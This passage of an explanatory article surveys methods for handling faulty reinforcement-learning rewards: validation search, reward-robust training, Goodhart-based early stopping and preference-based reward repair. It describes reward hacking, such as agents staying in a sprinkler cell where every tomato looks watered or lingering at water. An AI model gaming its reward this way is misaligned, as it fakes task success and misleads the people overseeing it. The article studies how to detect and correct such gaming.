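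A designer can overfit a validation set too. A full search scores 6,000 candidates in the same 25 environments, so some will score well because they suit those environments. Usaratniwart and colleagues found no sign of this, since test scores rose along with validation scores. But they drew the test and validation environments from the same range of two physical properties, and performance fell sharply when they pushed both properties well beyond that range. They also used only PPO, so a good validation score doesn't show that the reward would work with another algorithm.

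The full search takes about 490 million training steps in addition to the first 30 million. The total is about 17 times as many steps as ordinary training and 10 times as many as domain randomization, which used 50 million. Domain randomization is therefore the better choice when the designer can train in the additional environments.

### Training for the worst plausible reward

Another approach trains the agent to do reasonably well even if the written reward is wrong. In reward-robust reinforcement learning, the designer defines a set of plausible rewards around the written one. A second optimisation process, the adversary, searches this set for the reward under which the agent does worst, and the agent learns to do as well as possible under that reward.

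Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* that the set of rewards an adversary can choose from usually contains many that differ only by potential-based shaping. For example, if two actions lead to the same state, rewards of 1 and 0.4 give the same preference as rewards of 0.6 and 0, because the difference is 0.6 in both cases. An adversary that switches from one pair to the other changes the rewards without testing the agent on a different task.

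Their method removes this redundancy by choosing one reward to represent all those that differ only by potential-based shaping. A neural network learns a potential Φ, and the program subtracts its shaping reward:

r_core = r − [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)]

The network learns the Φ that makes the remaining reward as small as possible, under the same measure that defines the set of plausible rewards. The agent then trains on r_core with a standard algorithm and an extra term that keeps its actions either random or close to those of a reference policy. Liu and colleagues prove that, with either term, this method is equivalent to training against the adversary, so the program doesn't have to run the adversary.

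They compared this method with standard robust training on eight tasks, using PPO and five random seeds. With either extra term, the new method scored 9% to 108% higher on all eight tasks. For example, with the term that keeps the agent close to a reference policy, the average score rose from 1,583 to 3,288 on Half-Cheetah and from 373 to 418 on Humanoid.

These scores show that removing a potential-based component can help PPO learn, which fits the earlier evidence that rewards with the same optimal policy can differ greatly in how easy they are to learn from. They don't show that removing it protects against a wrong reward, because Liu and colleagues trained and scored the agents on the tasks' normal rewards.

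To test robustness, they changed the training reward at random so that walking backwards could pay, then scored the agents on the original reward. On Walker2d, a two-legged walking task, they also added back different amounts of the component that their method removes:

| Share of the component added back | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | −188 |
| 25% | −197 |
| 50% | −207 |
| 75% | −252 |
| All of it, as in standard robust training | −260 |

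The steady decline is good evidence that removing this component helped. Subtracting shaping based on a random potential gave a score of −226, with wide variation between runs, so the choice of potential mattered too. But agents trained on the normal reward scored about 3,000 on this task, so both methods failed with this much error in the reward, and the new one did only slightly better.

Robust training also protects only against errors that the designer's set includes. If the set is too small, the true reward lies outside it. If the set is very large, the agent has to prepare for rewards that nobody would want and may become too cautious to do the task well.

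### Stopping before the true reward falls

An agent trained on a faulty reward often improves at the real task before it gets worse. In soccer, for example, an agent given a bonus for touching the ball first has to learn to reach it, which is a useful skill. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the designer could stop training at the right moment, the agent would keep the improvement and avoid the decline.

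In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) measured how often increasing optimisation of a faulty reward eventually lowers the true reward. They used small environments, including grids of up to 14 × 14 cells and random environments with up to 512 states. They generated pairs of true and faulty rewards, then computed policies for the faulty reward under increasing optimisation pressure, from almost random at low pressure to optimal for the faulty reward at full pressure. In 19.3% of 30,400 experiments, the true reward peaked and then fell as the pressure increased.

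#### The stopping rule

They explain this geometrically. A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The expected return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by its reward, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in which the return rises fastest. If the directions for the true and faulty rewards are less than 90° apart, the first improvements on the faulty reward also improve the true one.

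The policy can't keep changing in the same direction forever. For example, once it never takes a certain action, it can't take that action any less. It then has to change direction, which may lower the true reward.

Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the two rewards is at most θ, and the policy is moving at an angle φ to the faulty reward's direction. In the worst case, the true reward points away on the other side, so the policy moves at an angle of φ + θ to it. The true reward is certain to rise only if this angle is below 90°, which is the same as:

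cos φ > sin θ

Cos φ is how fast the faulty reward is rising, as a share of its fastest possible rate. The designer should stop optimising when this share falls below sin θ. A less accurate reward has a larger θ, so optimisation has to stop sooner, at 50% of the fastest rate if θ is 30°, compared with 17% if θ is 10°.

#### What early stopping costs

The rule prevented a decline in every experiment, but it lost 10% to 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. In the 80.7% of experiments where full optimisation caused no decline, it led to the best policy, so stopping early could only reduce the true reward. The losses tended to be smaller when the two rewards were close.

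The rule also depends on a good estimate of θ. If the estimate is too high, the agent stops sooner than necessary, and if it is too low, the true reward can fall as much as it would without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgements of the agent's behaviour, but a designer who can get enough of these might do better to correct the reward.

Calculating how often a policy takes each action is easy in a small grid, but in a large environment the designer has to estimate these frequencies from recorded episodes, which can be slow and inaccurate. The experiments computed policies directly instead of training agents by trial and error. If a real agent's training follows a different path, the rule still prevents a decline but may stop at a worse point than necessary.

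Early stopping makes most sense when a decline in performance would be much worse than a mediocre result. It can't help with reward-function overfitting, where the agent does badly because the reward doesn't suit its learning algorithm.

### Repairing the reward from preferences

Stopping early leaves the faulty reward in place. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, instead learn a correction g and add it to the designer's reward:

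repaired reward = designer's reward + g(s, a, s′)

Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), also needs a reference policy, such as simple rules or a policy from an earlier project. The reference policy doesn't have to be good, only different enough from the agent's policy to make a useful comparison. Each round has three steps:

1. Train an agent on the current version of the reward.
2. Record trajectories from the agent and the reference policy, and ask which trajectory is better in each pair.
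3. Learn a new correction from all the answers so far.

When a person prefers the reference policy's trajectory to the agent's, a correction can fit that answer by raising the reward for the reference trajectory or lowering it for the agent's. A standard method would accept either, but PBRR favours lowering the reward for the agent's trajectory, because faulty reward functions usually give too much reward to undesirable behaviour. It also discourages corrections to pairs that the designer's reward function already ranks correctly. Both effects weaken as the number of correctly ranked pairs grows.

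In Hungry Thirsty, the reward [−1, 0.05, 0.1, 0.1] gave about −9 for an episode spent at the water and about −56 for one spent doing the task. A person comparing them would prefer the episode spent doing the task. PBRR would then try to lower the total for staying at the water by at least 47 points without changing the other total. Because g can depend on the agent's position and action, it could do this with a penalty for drinking when the agent isn't thirsty, which the original four numbers can't represent.

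#### The tomato-watering grid

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR in four environments. The simplest is a version of Leike and colleagues' tomato-watering grid, with the tomatoes rearranged to make the task harder. The agent has 100 steps to water all the tomatoes, and it gets true reward only for its first visit to each one. The designer's reward function also rewards the agent for being in a sprinkler cell, from which all the tomatoes look watered. The best policy under that function is to go to the sprinkler and stay there.

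The reference policy waters only a few of the tomatoes. In each round, the program recorded 19 trajectories from the agent and 19 from the reference policy, then paired each agent trajectory with each reference trajectory, for 361 pairs. A program, rather than a person, chose the preferred trajectory in each pair at random, with a higher probability of choosing the one with the higher true return.

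PBRR learned to outperform the reference policy, while three alternatives went wrong in different ways:

- **Learning a reward from scratch.** After about 1,800 comparisons, this method had learned to reward the agent whenever it entered a cell with a tomato. The agent stayed in one such cell instead of visiting the others, so the learned reward had turned a means into an end.
- **Correcting the reward without comparisons to the reference policy.** The agent kept heading for the sprinkler, and the method learned to reward the tomatoes along that route. It never explored the top half of the grid.
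- **Using PBRR with the standard way of fitting answers.** The correction gave too much reward to whatever the reference policy did, so the agent copied it and ignored the other tomatoes.

The other three environments simulate pandemic restrictions, insulin treatment and motorway traffic. PBRR matched or beat every alternative by the end of training in all four environments. It was significantly better than each alternative in at least one round in every environment except traffic. These results come from only three random seeds. PBRR also did well with a randomly initialised reference policy.

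#### Where the repair can fail

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use two small examples to show when PBRR works. In one, an agent chooses once among four places, A, B, C and D. The designer's reward ranks A first and D second, but D is the best and A is worse than C. The reference policy always goes to C. After one comparison, PBRR lowers the reward for A below that for C. The agent then goes to D, and the repair is complete.

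Now suppose B is the best place, but the designer's reward ranks it below D. The first comparison again leads the agent to D. The reward already correctly ranks D above C, so PBRR makes no further correction and the agent never tries B. The repaired reward leads to a better policy than the reference policy, but not to the best one.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once the agent's policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes that training finds the optimal policy for each repaired reward, and that the answers contain no mistakes and are based on how far each trajectory falls short of optimal behaviour. In the experiments, the answers included random mistakes and depended on total reward, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply there.

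If people made the comparisons at one minute each, a round would take about six hours for the 361 comparisons in the tomato grid and 104 hours for the 6,241 in the pandemic task. Ranking the tomato grid's 38 trajectories once would supply all 361 answers with less work, but people may find long trajectories hard to rank consistently. Each round also requires training a new agent, which took 100,000 steps in the tomato grid.

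A repaired reward can still contain faults that appear only with more training. New agents trained for longer on the repaired rewards did as well or better in the traffic and pandemic tasks. In the insulin task, their performance eventually got worse.
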